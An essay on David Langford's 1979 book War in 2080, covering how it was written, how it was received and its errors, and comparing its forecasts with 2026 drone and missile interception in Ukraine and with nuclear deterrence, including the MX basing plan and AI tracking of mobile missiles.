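# David Langford's "War in 2080" (1979): a forecast of military technology and how it compares with today's debates on military AI

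## How the book was written and what it covers

*War in 2080: The Future of Military Technology* is a popular nonfiction book by the British writer David Langford. It was published in April 1979, during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and surveys weapons from those of the 1970s to ones that might be used in a war between the stars. Langford was 26 and worked as a physicist at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. Nearly half the time between the book's publication and 2080 has now passed, which is long enough to compare it with later developments in guided missiles and the defences against them, nuclear strategy, and machines that take part in decisions to kill. The full text is not online, but parts of it appear there in reviewers' quotations and in a list of corrections and additions that Langford issued in August 1980.

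Langford graduated in physics from Oxford in 1974 and worked from 1975 to 1980 as a weapons physicist at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment in Aldermaston. According to the Acronym Institute, the laboratory researched, designed and manufactured Britain's nuclear warheads. Its staff worked under heavy secrecy. He has since worked as a freelance writer, mostly in science fiction, and has won 29 Hugo Awards, the field's best-known prize.

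Four publishers issued near-identical hardbacks in 1979: Westbridge (an imprint of David & Charles) and Book Club Associates in Britain, Morrow in the United States, and Cassell in Australia. Sphere followed with a paperback, which Langford dates to November 1980 in his errata sheet for *War in 2080* (1980) but to 1981 on his web page for the book. The discrepancy may come from a reprint, since the bibliographic site Author Wars lists a second Sphere printing in 1981.

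### The commission

The idea for the book came from the publisher. As Langford tells it in *My Secret Life with David & Charles*, a comic memoir of 1979, the editor Paul Barnett was good at thinking up punchy titles and then finding people to write the books. Barnett remembered Langford's name from an encyclopaedia article that a friend from Oxford had asked Langford to write. Over dinner in Reading, they agreed on a three-part outline: weapons of the day, weapons of the near future, and then, in Langford's summary, "rip off sf ideas".

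Barnett wanted a detailed synopsis within a week and a 5,000-word sample chapter the week after. Langford chose the subject that needed the least research, which was satellites, lasers and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which carry nuclear warheads. He called the chapter "War in Near Space" and was paid £100 for it. He signed a contract towards the end of 1977 with a deadline of 30 June 1978, started typing in earnest on 1 April, and aimed at 1,000 words a day while working full-time. One chapter in the synopsis bored him, so he dropped it. He spent a week in June cutting hard but still had 72,000 words, against the 65,000 in the contract. Barnett asked for three one-word changes.

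The year 2080 came from a title chosen before the book had an author. Langford reports no calculation behind the date, and he did not keep to it. Anthony Williams, a specialist in weapons technology who reviewed the book decades later, remarks that its last part goes far beyond anything achievable in a hundred years. The book is therefore better judged by whether Langford saw where a technology was heading, and why, than by whether each weapon he described arrives by 2080.

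### What the Aldermaston job contributed

Langford was a nuclear weapons physicist, but he names only sources that anybody could have bought and never mentions anything he learned at the laboratory. He took the newer science from two magazines, *New Scientist* and *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. He enjoyed their opposite politics, since the first tended to see new inventions as threats to the Third World and the second as Soviet plots. The older science came from his university textbooks and other relevant books he could get cheaply. For futuristic ideas he went through the 3,000 or so science fiction books in his house. He used a pocket calculator to check figures such as the energy released when planets collide.

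His silence proves little by itself, because section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911 made it a crime for a servant of the Crown to pass on official information without permission. The government guarded even the laboratory's history. Nearly four decades after Britain began its hydrogen bomb programme, *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, had to reconstruct the early years from a scientist's obituary, the disclosures of a man who had spent six months at Aldermaston, and declassified American papers.

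Other evidence fits the memoir, though. When Langford extended the bibliography in 1980, he added Peter Laurie's *Beneath the City Streets*, an outsider's inquiry into the British government's preparations for nuclear war. The commission came through an encyclopaedia article and a friend of a friend. A blurb for one edition, reproduced on the book site Margins, calls Langford a "British physicist and science writer" and doesn't mention Aldermaston. The only possible trace of his job there is the choice of sample chapter, since he must have already known something about ICBMs and lasers to write 5,000 words on them with "minimal research". But a physics degree and a lifetime of science fiction would explain that knowledge equally well.

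Langford did use his experience of the job in a novel, *The Leaky Establishment* (1984). It is about Roy Tappen, a scientist at an invented British nuclear weapons centre who accidentally takes home the plutonium core of a warhead. He gets it out easily, but returning it past the guards proves almost impossible, and the plot follows his attempts. Tom Easton, reviewing the book for the magazine *Analog*, saw a chilling side to the comedy in experts so used to dangerous materials that they stop taking reasonable precautions. Rich Horton, who had spent college summers at two American physics laboratories, wrote in *Reinstituted Review* that the bureaucratic habits "ring very true indeed".

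The novel is a farce, which makes it weak evidence about a real workplace, and neither reviewer had worked at Aldermaston. The closest thing to an insider's verdict comes from the laboratory's own staff journal, which called the novel "An agreeable romp". Langford's small press, Ansible Editions, declines "strenuously" to comment on any likeness on its page for *The Leaky Establishment* (2013). Still, the novel is about procedures, security officers and bored clever people, the sort of things a physicist could learn about at the laboratory and describe without breaking the law.

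### From Earth to the stars

According to Williams, Langford's working assumptions are that the world will not run out of energy before a replacement, possibly nuclear fusion, is ready, and that it will avoid an all-out nuclear war. People feared both outcomes in 1979, after the oil shock of 1973 and during the arms race, but Langford has to set them aside because either would leave no spacefaring civilisation to fight the wars in his later chapters. The publisher's jacket text, which Langford reprints, makes the bolder claim that civilisation "will expand too swiftly to be destroyed by the military". On that view, people will settle other worlds before anyone has the means to kill them all.

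Langford begins with the history of weapons up to the 1970s, then discusses how ordinary weapons, such as guns, would behave in space. He next explains the types, workings and effects of nuclear weapons. Among newer devices, he discusses lasers at some length and covers fuel-air explosives (which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it), crowd-control weapons, and chemical and biological agents. He also considers ways of turning nature into a weapon, such as setting off earthquakes or tsunamis. In a line added in 1980, he mentions spraying lakes with oil so that less water evaporates and neighbours downwind lose their rain.

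The book then turns to space, though the order is less tidy than Williams's summary suggests. According to the errata sheet, space stations appear on page 92, cruise missiles on page 99 and the oil on the lakes on page 131. Page 152 discusses satellites that would collect solar power, and Langford corrects himself on where they would go. The hardback had evidently placed them at the Lagrangian points, where the pull of the Earth and the Moon lets a station hold its position relative to both. Followers of the American physicist Gerard O'Neill hoped to build colonies there. Most plans put the satellites closer to the Earth, in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles once a day and can stay above the same part of the planet.

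The interplanetary and interstellar chapters cover beam weapons and countermeasures, antimatter, hostile aliens, and the destruction of whole planets or only of the life on them. According to the jacket text, the book covers strategy and supply as well as gadgets. Supply matters because blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in a week. An attacker would need more than a trillion tonnes of antimatter to release that much energy. A war that destroys planets would therefore require a society with far more energy than one that had only managed to replace oil with fusion in time.

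By page 173 the book has reached travel close to the speed of light, and on page 217 it reaches the end of the universe. Science fiction writers had long described the view from a ship near light speed as a "starbow", a rainbow-coloured band of stars around a circle of darkness straight ahead. Later calculations showed that the stars do crowd together in front and thin out behind, and their light shifts towards blue ahead and red behind, but no rainbow forms. Langford noted in the errata sheet, with some regret, that "this lovely and evocative image was the product of bad physics". He also added that a scheme for travelling faster than light might deliver the ship as "highly disorganized gravity waves".

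Langford reused this part of the research in *The Space Eater* (1982), his first straight science fiction novel, where the weapons range from handguns to planet-wreckers. James Nicoll, who reviewed it in *Lost Voices 18* (2000), describes a "nullbomb" that explodes with the force of a million megatons, and a small black hole that Earth's government drops into a disobedient colony planet. Nicoll liked the novel, but he thinks such a small, hot black hole would blow nearby matter away, giving the colonists much longer than the 500 hours the plot allows them.

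### Reception and errors

Two notices from 1979 are easy to find, but neither is very informative. Kirkus Reviews called the book a "fast-paced compendium" of every means of warfare in science and science fiction, and the quotation from Publishers Weekly is the single word "Brilliant". Both quotations come from the paperback, where a publisher used them to promote the book. The Publishers Weekly notice included the phrase "A brilliant writer", and Langford recalls that Barnett, who sent it to him, joked that this meant a writer with a brilliant editor. Langford also recalls that the book was "reasonably well reviewed", but he has mislaid the clippings.

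Williams's review is more useful, because he knew the subject and had hindsight. He found little wrong with the account of existing weapons, thought the science had hardly changed, and could not name a better discussion of advanced weaponry for readers without scientific training. He complained that Langford worries about energy but overlooks shortages of other essentials such as water, treats climate change only as something an enemy might cause on purpose, and doesn't cover stealth. He also rejected the idea that war would become steadily more high-tech, citing the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

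He also caught some plain mistakes. Langford repeatedly confuses the weight of a bomb with the weight of the explosive in it. The RAF's Second World War Grand Slam bomb weighed ten tons, but only about half of that was explosive. Langford also expands MIRV, the term for a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target, as "Multiple Independently Retargetable Vehicles", which wrongly implies that the targets can change in flight. This is an odd mistake for someone who worked on nuclear weapons, and another reason to doubt that much of the book came from what he learned at work.

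Neither mistake is on the errata sheet. Its 25 entries are a mix of misprints, updates, second thoughts and extra jokes. One entry updates the hardback's mention of "the abandoned Skylab", the American space station, which fell out of orbit in July 1979, less than three months after publication. Another adds a paragraph on cruise missiles, in which Langford qualifies his own case for them.

Only three entries simply replace one quantity with another. On page 205, "less than two" becomes "less than four", and on page 116, "perhaps millions" becomes "many thousands". The worst error is on page 149, where "nearly 43 kilotons" should have been "some 43 megatons", about a thousand times more.

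The sheet does not reproduce the sentence around that last figure, but Langford was probably writing about antimatter and mixed up grams and kilograms. When matter meets antimatter, all the mass turns into energy, according to E = mc². One kilogram of each releases 2 × (3 × 10⁸)², or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules. A megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT, is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so this is 43 megatons. One gram of each releases 43 kilotons.

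If so, he understood the physics but made a mistake with the units, which is easy to do when writing 1,000 words a day after work. Barnett's three one-word changes do not suggest that anyone at the publisher had redone the sums. Some of the wrong figures are too high and others too low, so there is no sign that Langford was inflating his numbers for effect. At least one calculation he rewrote for the sheet is sound. He says that 0.3 tons of TNT could lift a ten-ton weight more than 12 kilometres, and the true height is about 12.8. Anyone who quotes a figure from the 1979 hardback should still recalculate it first.

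The harshest short judgement of the book is in the *Weapons* entry of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which calls it "competent though now long superseded". Langford himself is one of the entry's two signatories. It is initialled BS and DRL, and the second set stands for David Rowland Langford, who has helped edit the encyclopedia for many years. The same sentence describes the book as a survey of the "science-fictional armoury" of its time. That description fits the last third of Barnett's outline better than the first two thirds, and it is more modest than the book's subtitle, *The Future of Military Technology*.

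### Langford on prediction

Langford gave a talk on failed forecasts, *A Load of Crystal Balls*, at the British science fiction convention Novacon in 1985. In it he discussed a newer book, *The Third Millennium*, a history of the years 2000 to 3000 that he had written with Brian Stableford. The two had repeatedly described the book as "speculation – not prediction", but the jacket of the American edition presented them as believing they could predict the next thousand years. *War in 2080* had been presented in a similar way, with a date in its title and jacket copy about extrapolating current trends into the future.

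In the talk, Langford mocks extrapolation, which he calls "Spot the Trend". He jokes that the pundits of 1982 looked at their graphs and expected every person and goldfish in Britain to own 38.61 home computers by November 1985. He also mocks Herman Kahn, the American strategist and futurologist, borrowing the critic Clive James's parody of Kahn's method: whatever is happening now will go on happening, only more so, unless something stops it.

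Langford says that a history running to the year 3000, as *The Third Millennium* does, needs "a little optimism about the immediate future", since it would otherwise have to describe 950 years of survivors eating bats. This repeats the second working assumption of *War in 2080*, and he defends it as something the story needs, without claiming that it is likely. He treated dates even more lightly. *The Third Millennium* puts the last nuclear skirmish in history at the New Year celebrations of 2079, a date he says he chose because he had grown bored with doomsday weapons.

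Langford raised a different difficulty much later, in an interview with Justin Richards for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Real space equipment turned out to resemble Robert Heinlein's careful stories about space flight and space suits, but many people at NASA had grown up on those stories, so Langford asked whether Heinlein was "predictive or just influential".

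## Cruise missiles, lasers and small "intelligent" interceptors

The easiest forecast in *War in 2080* to check is in a paragraph that Langford added to page 99 in 1980. It concerns the cruise missile, a pilotless, winged, jet-powered missile that flies low and guides itself to its target. The hardback had made a case for this weapon, and in the corrected text Langford stressed its size, writing that a modern bomber could carry up to 20 and a ship or submarine many more. In the new paragraph he called this "a short-term argument". Cruise missiles might dominate for years or decades, but sooner or later something would beat them. His examples were ground-based laser cannon and "tiny, 'intelligent' interceptors", small missiles that destroy other missiles in flight and would be "whole orders of magnitude smaller and cheaper" than the interceptors needed against ICBMs. Until somebody fought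 a decisive war, he wrote, "the slow battle for superiority in offence and defence is unending".

### How a 1970s cruise missile found its way

None of the passages of the book that are online describes the guidance, so what follows is background from the period. In 1979 the new American cruise missiles were still in flight tests. Their ancestor was the German V-1 of 1944, which could hit a city but little smaller. (The hardback printed "V-2", a ballistic rocket, and the errata sheet corrects it.)

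The main problem was drift. A missile's gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and its computer adds these up to estimate its position. Small errors add up too, and after an hour the estimate could be wrong by about a kilometre. American engineers corrected it with a method called terrain contour matching:

1. Before launch, mapmakers divide a strip of land on the route into square cells and store the average height of each cell in the missile's computer.
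2. Over that strip, a radar altimeter measures the missile's clearance above the ground, and a barometric altimeter measures its height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the height of the ground.
3. The missile repeats the measurement at regular intervals, which produces a row of heights.
4. The computer compares this row with each possible row on the map and picks the one with the smallest average difference. The match shows how far the missile has strayed, and the autopilot steers it back.

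Suppose the missile measures ground heights of 40, 55, 90 and 70 metres. One row on the map reads 42, 53, 92 and 69, an average difference of 1.75 metres. The next row reads 60, 58, 61 and 75, an average difference of 14.25 metres, so the missile must be over the first. Real rows were much longer. The missile crossed several mapped strips, with finer cells near the target, which reduced the error in its position to some tens of metres. The method failed over the sea and over flat land, where the rows are all alike.

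The cruise missile's guidance was about as advanced as any weapon's in the late 1970s, and it worked by doing arithmetic on stored numbers. People chose the target and the route, and if the target had moved, the missile would have hit its old location. Today it would be called an automated weapon, one that carries out a fixed sequence without a person steering it. Guiding Langford's interceptor would have been harder, since it had to find a small, fast target and keep aiming at it. Heat-seeking missiles already did a simple version of this by following a hot exhaust. Langford's inverted commas around "intelligent" suggest that he had nothing much more advanced in mind.

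### What limits a laser

Langford was cautious about lasers. In another addition, on page 73, he mentions a test "under ideal conditions" in which a large laser destroyed a small anti-tank missile 1 kilometre away, and comments, "It's a start." He probably meant the US Navy's 1978 tests in California, in which a chemical laser of about 400 kilowatts shot down TOW anti-tank missiles in flight.

One kilometre is a short range, and the reasons are mostly physical. Even a perfect beam spreads, making a spot about 2.44λR/D across at a distance R, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the mirror that focuses the light. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a 30-centimetre mirror, the spot is 8 millimetres wide at 1 kilometre and 8 centimetres wide at 10, so the same power is spread over a hundred times the area. The 1978 laser had nearly four times that wavelength, so the same mirror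 would have produced a spot nearly four times as wide.

Fog, cloud, rain and dust also absorb and scatter the light. In clear weather, turbulence makes the beam wander. A strong beam also heats the air along its path, and the heated air acts like a weak lens that spreads the light further.

Finally, a laser has to keep its beam on one part of the target until it burns through, which often takes several seconds, and it can deal with only one target at a time. A jet drone flying at 600 km/h covers 5 kilometres in 30 seconds. If a laser with that range needs five seconds for each target, including aiming, it can stop at most six drones that arrive together.

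Israel has gone furthest with laser weapons. Its forces shot down dozens of drones with lower-powered lasers during the war with Hezbollah in 2024, but the Israeli count doesn't include the number of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. In December 2025 the manufacturer Rafael delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts with a range of up to 10 kilometres and an advertised cost of a few dollars a shot.

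Britain's DragonFire is roughly half as powerful. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that the laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h, at £10 a shot, which covers little more than the electricity. The ministry also placed a £316 million order to put DragonFire on Royal Navy ships from 2027.

A target flying at 650 km/h is nearly as fast as many cruise missiles, so Langford was right that lasers would one day threaten them. But this took more than four decades, and a laser protects only what is within a few kilometres of it. In Ukraine, where by far the most interceptions take place, lasers are hardly used. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) credits aircraft, missiles, mobile gun crews, drone operators and jamming.

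### Small interceptors over Ukraine

The other half of the forecast has proved more accurate. Russia's most common long-range weapon is the Shahed, a propeller-driven drone of Iranian design that follows a programmed route to a fixed target. It does the job of a cruise missile more slowly and cheaply, and shooting it down with a large missile costs far more than the drone itself. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives the example of a $5 million PAC-3, a missile used by the American Patriot system, fired at a $100,000 Shahed.

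Ukraine responded with interceptor drones. One of the best known, the Sting, has a partly 3D-printed body and a thermal camera. It flies at up to 343 km/h, reaches targets 25 to 37 kilometres away and costs about $2,100, according to a booklet from EOKHUB. In April, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian defence adviser put the average price of an interceptor drone at up to $3,000. By February, interceptors were destroying about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine brought down, according to Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026).

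Langford's comparison was with interceptors for ICBMs. The American Ground-Based Interceptor, which has to hit a warhead in space, weighs more than 20 tonnes and costs roughly $75 million. An interceptor drone weighs a few kilograms and costs $3,000, one 25,000th as much. Accounting for misses hardly changes the ratio. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports a success rate of over 60% for interceptor drones, or about $5,000 per kill. The American interceptor has hit its target in a little over half of its tests, so a hit costs perhaps $130 million. The difference is more than four orders of magnitude, so Langford's "whole orders of magnitude" was a fair description.

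But the $5,000 figure understates the full cost. Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* warns that published costs per interception are hard to establish and often ignore the hit rate. They also leave out people and radar. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, two American soldiers, Bower and Martire (2026), concluded from a P1-Sun course that the drones are of little use without disciplined operators, crew tactics and a complete set of ground equipment.

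A more serious objection is that a propeller-driven Shahed flies at under 200 km/h, while Langford was writing about jet-powered missiles. Ukraine stops most of those too, but with much bigger weapons, mainly fighters and large anti-aircraft missiles, which Langford's paragraph doesn't mention. In a raid in February 2026 it shot down every cruise missile, using F-16 and Mirage fighters for many of them, according to ArmyInform's *All cruise missiles destroyed, shot down* (2026). The aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, quoted in LB.ua's *Cheap spam* (2026), puts the usual interception rate in large attacks at around 96% for the Kh-101 and Kalibr, two of Russia's main cruise missiles.

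He was also right to treat ballistic missiles as a separate, harder problem. Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). ICBMs have much longer ranges than these missiles and are even faster.

### The jet drones

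Russia responded to the interceptor drones with faster drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) uses weekly counts to show that Ukraine had the advantage in the spring. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. The new drones reach 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. They are a fairer test of Langford's forecast than the older Shaheds because they are pilotless, winged and jet-powered and guide themselves to a target.

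A Sting cannot catch one from behind. If it attacks head-on, the two close at about 260 metres a second, and an operator who first sees the target a kilometre away has less than four seconds to react. Gun crews are little better off. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that their reaction time can fall from about a minute to six seconds.

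In September Ukraine stopped only about 55% of 2,730 jet drones. By early December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80%, compared with 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Faster interceptor drones helped. Three types were in use by October, with speeds of up to 700 km/h (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks*). But Drapatyi also credited F-16s with 40% of the jet drones shot down and complained of a shortage of missiles for the F-16s.

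All these rates come from one side in a war, and some official counts include drones that jamming sent off course. The trend is more believable than any single figure, because the same officials admitted the bad months. The trend is also unfavorable to Ukraine. In one week in late November, it failed to shoot down 255 jet drones but only about 70 other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

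The weapon closest to the one Langford imagined is the Banderol, a small Russian cruise missile with a Chinese engine made for model aircraft. It costs up to $50,000, according to LB.ua. In October Ukraine shot down 143 of them, compared with 34 of the larger Kh-101, Kalibr and Iskander-K cruise missiles. Khrapchynskyi said in August that no cheap interceptor could stop a Banderol and called for one costing up to $15,000. At that price, Ukraine could fire three at each Banderol and still spend less than Russia. In September Brave1, a state-backed Ukrainian technology programme, announced that an unnamed system was destroying Banderols for much less than they cost, according to Militarnyi's *Russian S8000 Banderol Missiles Now Being Shot Down* (2026). The system had destroyed at least four by then, so this part of the forecast has only begun to come true.

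Langford's description of offence and defence overtaking each other fits these developments well, but he got the pace wrong. He imagined a slow contest that a war would settle. In Ukraine the advantage shifted within months, and the war itself drove the shifts because each side could see every night what had worked.

### What the operator still does

The same speed is reducing the human role in interception. Euromaidan Press reported that in a combat trial in June 2026, an operator selected a Shahed on a screen with one click. The interceptor then flew towards the drone, recognised it with AI at close range and steered itself into it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that 95% of the process from launch to impact was automated.

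This "intelligence" differs from terrain matching because the interceptor has to recognise a moving object that it meets in flight, whereas the 1970s missile compared the ground with a map that people had prepared. A person still picks the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense of one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Keeping a person in that role will be hard if targets get much faster. Khrapchynskyi expects interceptors for the Banderol to need "a much higher level of automation".

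### Finding the missile

Lasers and interceptors are useless until the defender has found the target, a problem Langford's paragraph does not discuss. A cruise missile flies low so that the curve of the Earth hides it from radar on the ground. Small radars can detect a target at an altitude of 20 to 50 metres from up to 15 kilometres away, according to LB.ua. If the missile flies at 600 km/h, the defender has at most 90 seconds' warning. Ukraine has therefore acquired Swedish radar aircraft, which can detect targets 300 to 400 kilometres away from an altitude of 6,000 metres.

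Stealth, the use of shapes and materials that reflect less radar, makes the problem worse. Williams notes that the book leaves it out, but grants that it came later. Lockheed had secretly flown a stealth prototype in December 1977, but the American government didn't confirm the programme until August 1980, after the book was published. A writer who relied on magazines could hardly have covered it properly. Stealth still matters here because even cheap missiles now use it. The Banderol's shape, for example, makes it harder to see on radar, so a defender who buys $15,000 interceptors will also need a great many radars.

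### "Very difficult to go back"

Williams objected to the book's picture of ever more high-tech war, specifically to its claims, in one passage, that "high technology limits you to fighting large-scale technological war" and that "it's very difficult to go back". He pointed out that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had better radios, night sights and support from precision-guided weapons than their predecessors in the Second World War, but were "still kicking down doors and shooting people at close range".

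Ukraine's air defence provides more examples of old weapons still in use. *Ukraine's Brave1 says it can down Russia's Banderol missiles* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian troops shot down Banderols in July 2026 with Bofors L70 guns, a design of the late 1940s. In September a MiG-29 shot one down with an R-60, a Soviet missile of the 1970s. The F-16 entered service in January 1979, three months before *War in 2080* came out.

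But the old guns and fighters are now part of a new system, and they depend on its radars and communications to find their targets in time. When the United States restricted some satellite services in October 2026, the restrictions showed how much Ukraine relied on American technology, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). When Russia switched to jets, Ukraine had to find faster interceptors or let nearly half of the jets through.

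American troops in Afghanistan could fight with rifles because their enemy was not firing cruise missiles at them. Ukraine does not have that choice, and neither would most countries at war with an industrial power. Cheap drones therefore support Langford's view more than Williams's, although the technology that Langford expected to lock countries into large-scale war now includes a $2,100 drone with printed parts.

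## Nuclear weapons and deterrence

An air defence that stops 96% of conventional cruise missiles performs very well. If the missiles carried nuclear warheads, each one that got through could destroy a city, so no country relies on interception alone against a nuclear attack. Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation.

The threat of retaliation works only if the attacker cannot first destroy the weapons that would carry it out. Strategists therefore care a great deal about the second strike, a nuclear retaliation by forces that survive the enemy's first attack. A country that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses them. Its enemy knows this and therefore has a reason to fire even earlier.

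*War in 2080* starts from a peace that depends on deterrence. Langford reprints the jacket text, in which the publisher wrote that peace was "maintained solely by the ever-present threat of a war more destructive" than any before it. The jacket's claim about civilisation expanding too swiftly therefore referred to people outrunning a danger that already existed in 1979.

### Outrunning the weapons

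Space settlement already lagged behind weapons technology in 1979. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear warheads between them, and an ICBM could fly from one country to the other in half an hour, but nobody lived permanently away from the Earth. Nobody does in 2026 either, and the ten or so people usually in orbit rely on supplies from the ground. The publisher's claim depends on a settlement that could carry on without the Earth, and no country is close to building one.

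Langford's working assumption that the world avoids an all-out nuclear war has held so far. Neither the errata sheet nor the jacket contains an argument for it, and Williams, who read the whole book, mentions none.

The absence of all-out nuclear war since 1979 is weaker evidence than it looks that the world will avoid one until 2080. If the chance of such a war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it would be 62% over 47 years (0.99⁴⁷), but only 36% over the 101 years to 2080. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with a risk that would make Langford's future unlikely. For an even chance of reaching 2080, the yearly risk would have to be just under 0.7%, and nobody knows how to measure it that precisely.

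### Ten tons for every victim

To convey the scale of nuclear weapons, Langford imagined lifting a separate ten-ton weight for each member of "the opposition", "to be dropped on each hapless victim" (p. 57). Lifting each weight would take 0.3 tons of TNT, which is the share for each person.

A ton of TNT releases 4.184 × 10⁹ joules, so 0.3 tons release about 1.26 × 10⁹. Lifting a mass m to a height h takes mgh joules, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Ten tonnes is 10,000 kilograms, so:

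h = 1.26 × 10⁹ / (10,000 × 9.81) ≈ 12,800 metres

The image is startling, but 0.3 tons per person was small for the period. If the opposition was the Soviet Union, with about 260 million people, the total comes to 78 megatons. The whole American stockpile was more than 5,000 megatons, or roughly 20 tons for each Soviet citizen.

An average per head is also a poor guide to how many people the weapons could kill. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. Eight 125-kiloton warheads therefore destroy twice the area that one 1-megaton warhead does, although the total energy is the same.

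Even a large surplus may have had a purpose. If a surprise attack had destroyed 95% of the American stockpile, the remaining 250 megatons would still have been the equivalent of about a ton of TNT for each Soviet citizen. Planners could justify an enormous arsenal by assuming that they would lose most of it, but the other side could interpret the same arsenal as preparation for a first strike.

### The neutron bomb

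A threat to kill hundreds of millions of people is hard to believe when the quarrel is over something smaller. One response was the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast. A 1-kiloton version could kill tank crews with radiation at about the same distance as a 10-kiloton fission bomb. NATO planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany while destroying fewer German towns. President Jimmy Carter postponed production in April 1978, within days of Langford starting to type the book.

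The neutron bomb was topical enough for the publisher to sell the book as a history of arms "from the slingshot to the neutron bomb", in a blurb that survives on Goodreads. Langford joked about the weapon in his additions of 1980. On page 50, after a sentence ending in "blast damage", he inserted a slogan attributed to the bomb's opponents: "This fiendish weapon kills people and spares property!" He also gave a photograph of First World War defences a new caption, which ends, "Even the horseshoe is thought to be ineffective against neutron bombs."

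The slogan exaggerates, since even 1 kiloton flattens ordinary houses within about half a kilometre. The opponents' more serious objection was that leaders might be quicker to use a weapon that did less damage. Supporters argued that this made the threat more believable and therefore less likely to be tested. Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981, and the United States scrapped the weapons after the Cold War with the argument still unsettled.

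It has since returned. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who said in August that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball counts "more usable" tactical weapons among the things making nuclear war more likely.

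### Hiding the MX

By the late 1970s American planners feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy ICBMs in their silos. One hit on the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, could destroy all ten. Langford's hardback evidently described a plan to hide the missiles in tunnels. In 1980 he added an alternative that kept the missiles "constantly moving about in giant trucks" and saved the cost of the tunnels.

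Carter chose a different version in September 1979, five months after the book came out. The air force would shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, 23 for each missile. Even if one Soviet warhead were always enough to destroy one target, the difference is large:

- With 200 missiles in 200 silos, the attacker spends 200 warheads and destroys 2,000.
- With 200 missiles somewhere in 4,600 shelters, the attacker has to hit every shelter, and spends 4,600 warheads to destroy the same 2,000.

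The Soviet Union had roughly 5,000 warheads on its ICBMs, so the attack would have used nearly all of them. A smaller attack would have achieved little. If the attacker fired 1,000 warheads, each with an 85% chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at, it would destroy an average of 200 × (1,000 / 4,600) × 0.85, or about 37 missiles. The other 163 would still carry 1,630 warheads.

One weakness of the plan was that the Soviet Union could build more warheads, perhaps for less than the shelters cost, unless a treaty prevented it. The plan also depended on keeping secret which shelters held missiles, because a spy or sensor that revealed them would cut the number of targets from 4,600 to 200.

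Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981. From 1986 the air force put 50 MX missiles, by then called Peacekeepers, into old silos in Wyoming. This put 500 warheads in 50 known places, which was the problem the planners had set out to solve. The American second strike depended mainly on submarines. The air force retired the last Peacekeepers in 2005.

The Soviet Union began deploying truck-mounted ICBMs with the Topol in 1985, and Russia and China both have them today. Langford's afterthought about trucks describes their forces better than it describes anything the United States built.

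### Could AI find the missiles?

Nothing in the errata sheet, the jacket or Williams's review suggests that Langford predicted today's debate about AI and nuclear weapons, but the modern comparison depends on the same secrecy that the MX missile needed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that AI could destabilise deterrence even as it improves targeting and strategic warning.

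The worry about mobile missiles is that an attacker could track every truck carrying them, which would make them no safer than missiles in silos. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and software can sort the images much faster than human analysts.

To hit a truck, the attacker needs frequent sightings and fast missiles as well as clever software. A truck driving at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen by the time a missile arrives 30 minutes later. That is an area of about 1,960 square kilometres if the truck can leave the road. If a warhead wrecks any truck within 3 kilometres, it covers 28 square kilometres, so the attacker needs about 70 warheads for one truck. If a submarine close to the coast fires at a fresh sighting, and the flight takes ten minutes, the number falls to about eight. Both numbers would be lower if the truck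 had to stay on roads.

The software also has to tell launchers from other vehicles. If there were 100 launchers among 100,000 heavy trucks, a program that classified 99% of each correctly would find 99 launchers and wrongly flag 1,000 trucks. Further sensors could correct many of these mistakes, but the defender can add decoys, tunnels and camouflage.

Even very good tracking might not be enough. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6%. Few leaders would risk losing several cities at those odds. Submarines are also harder to find than trucks.

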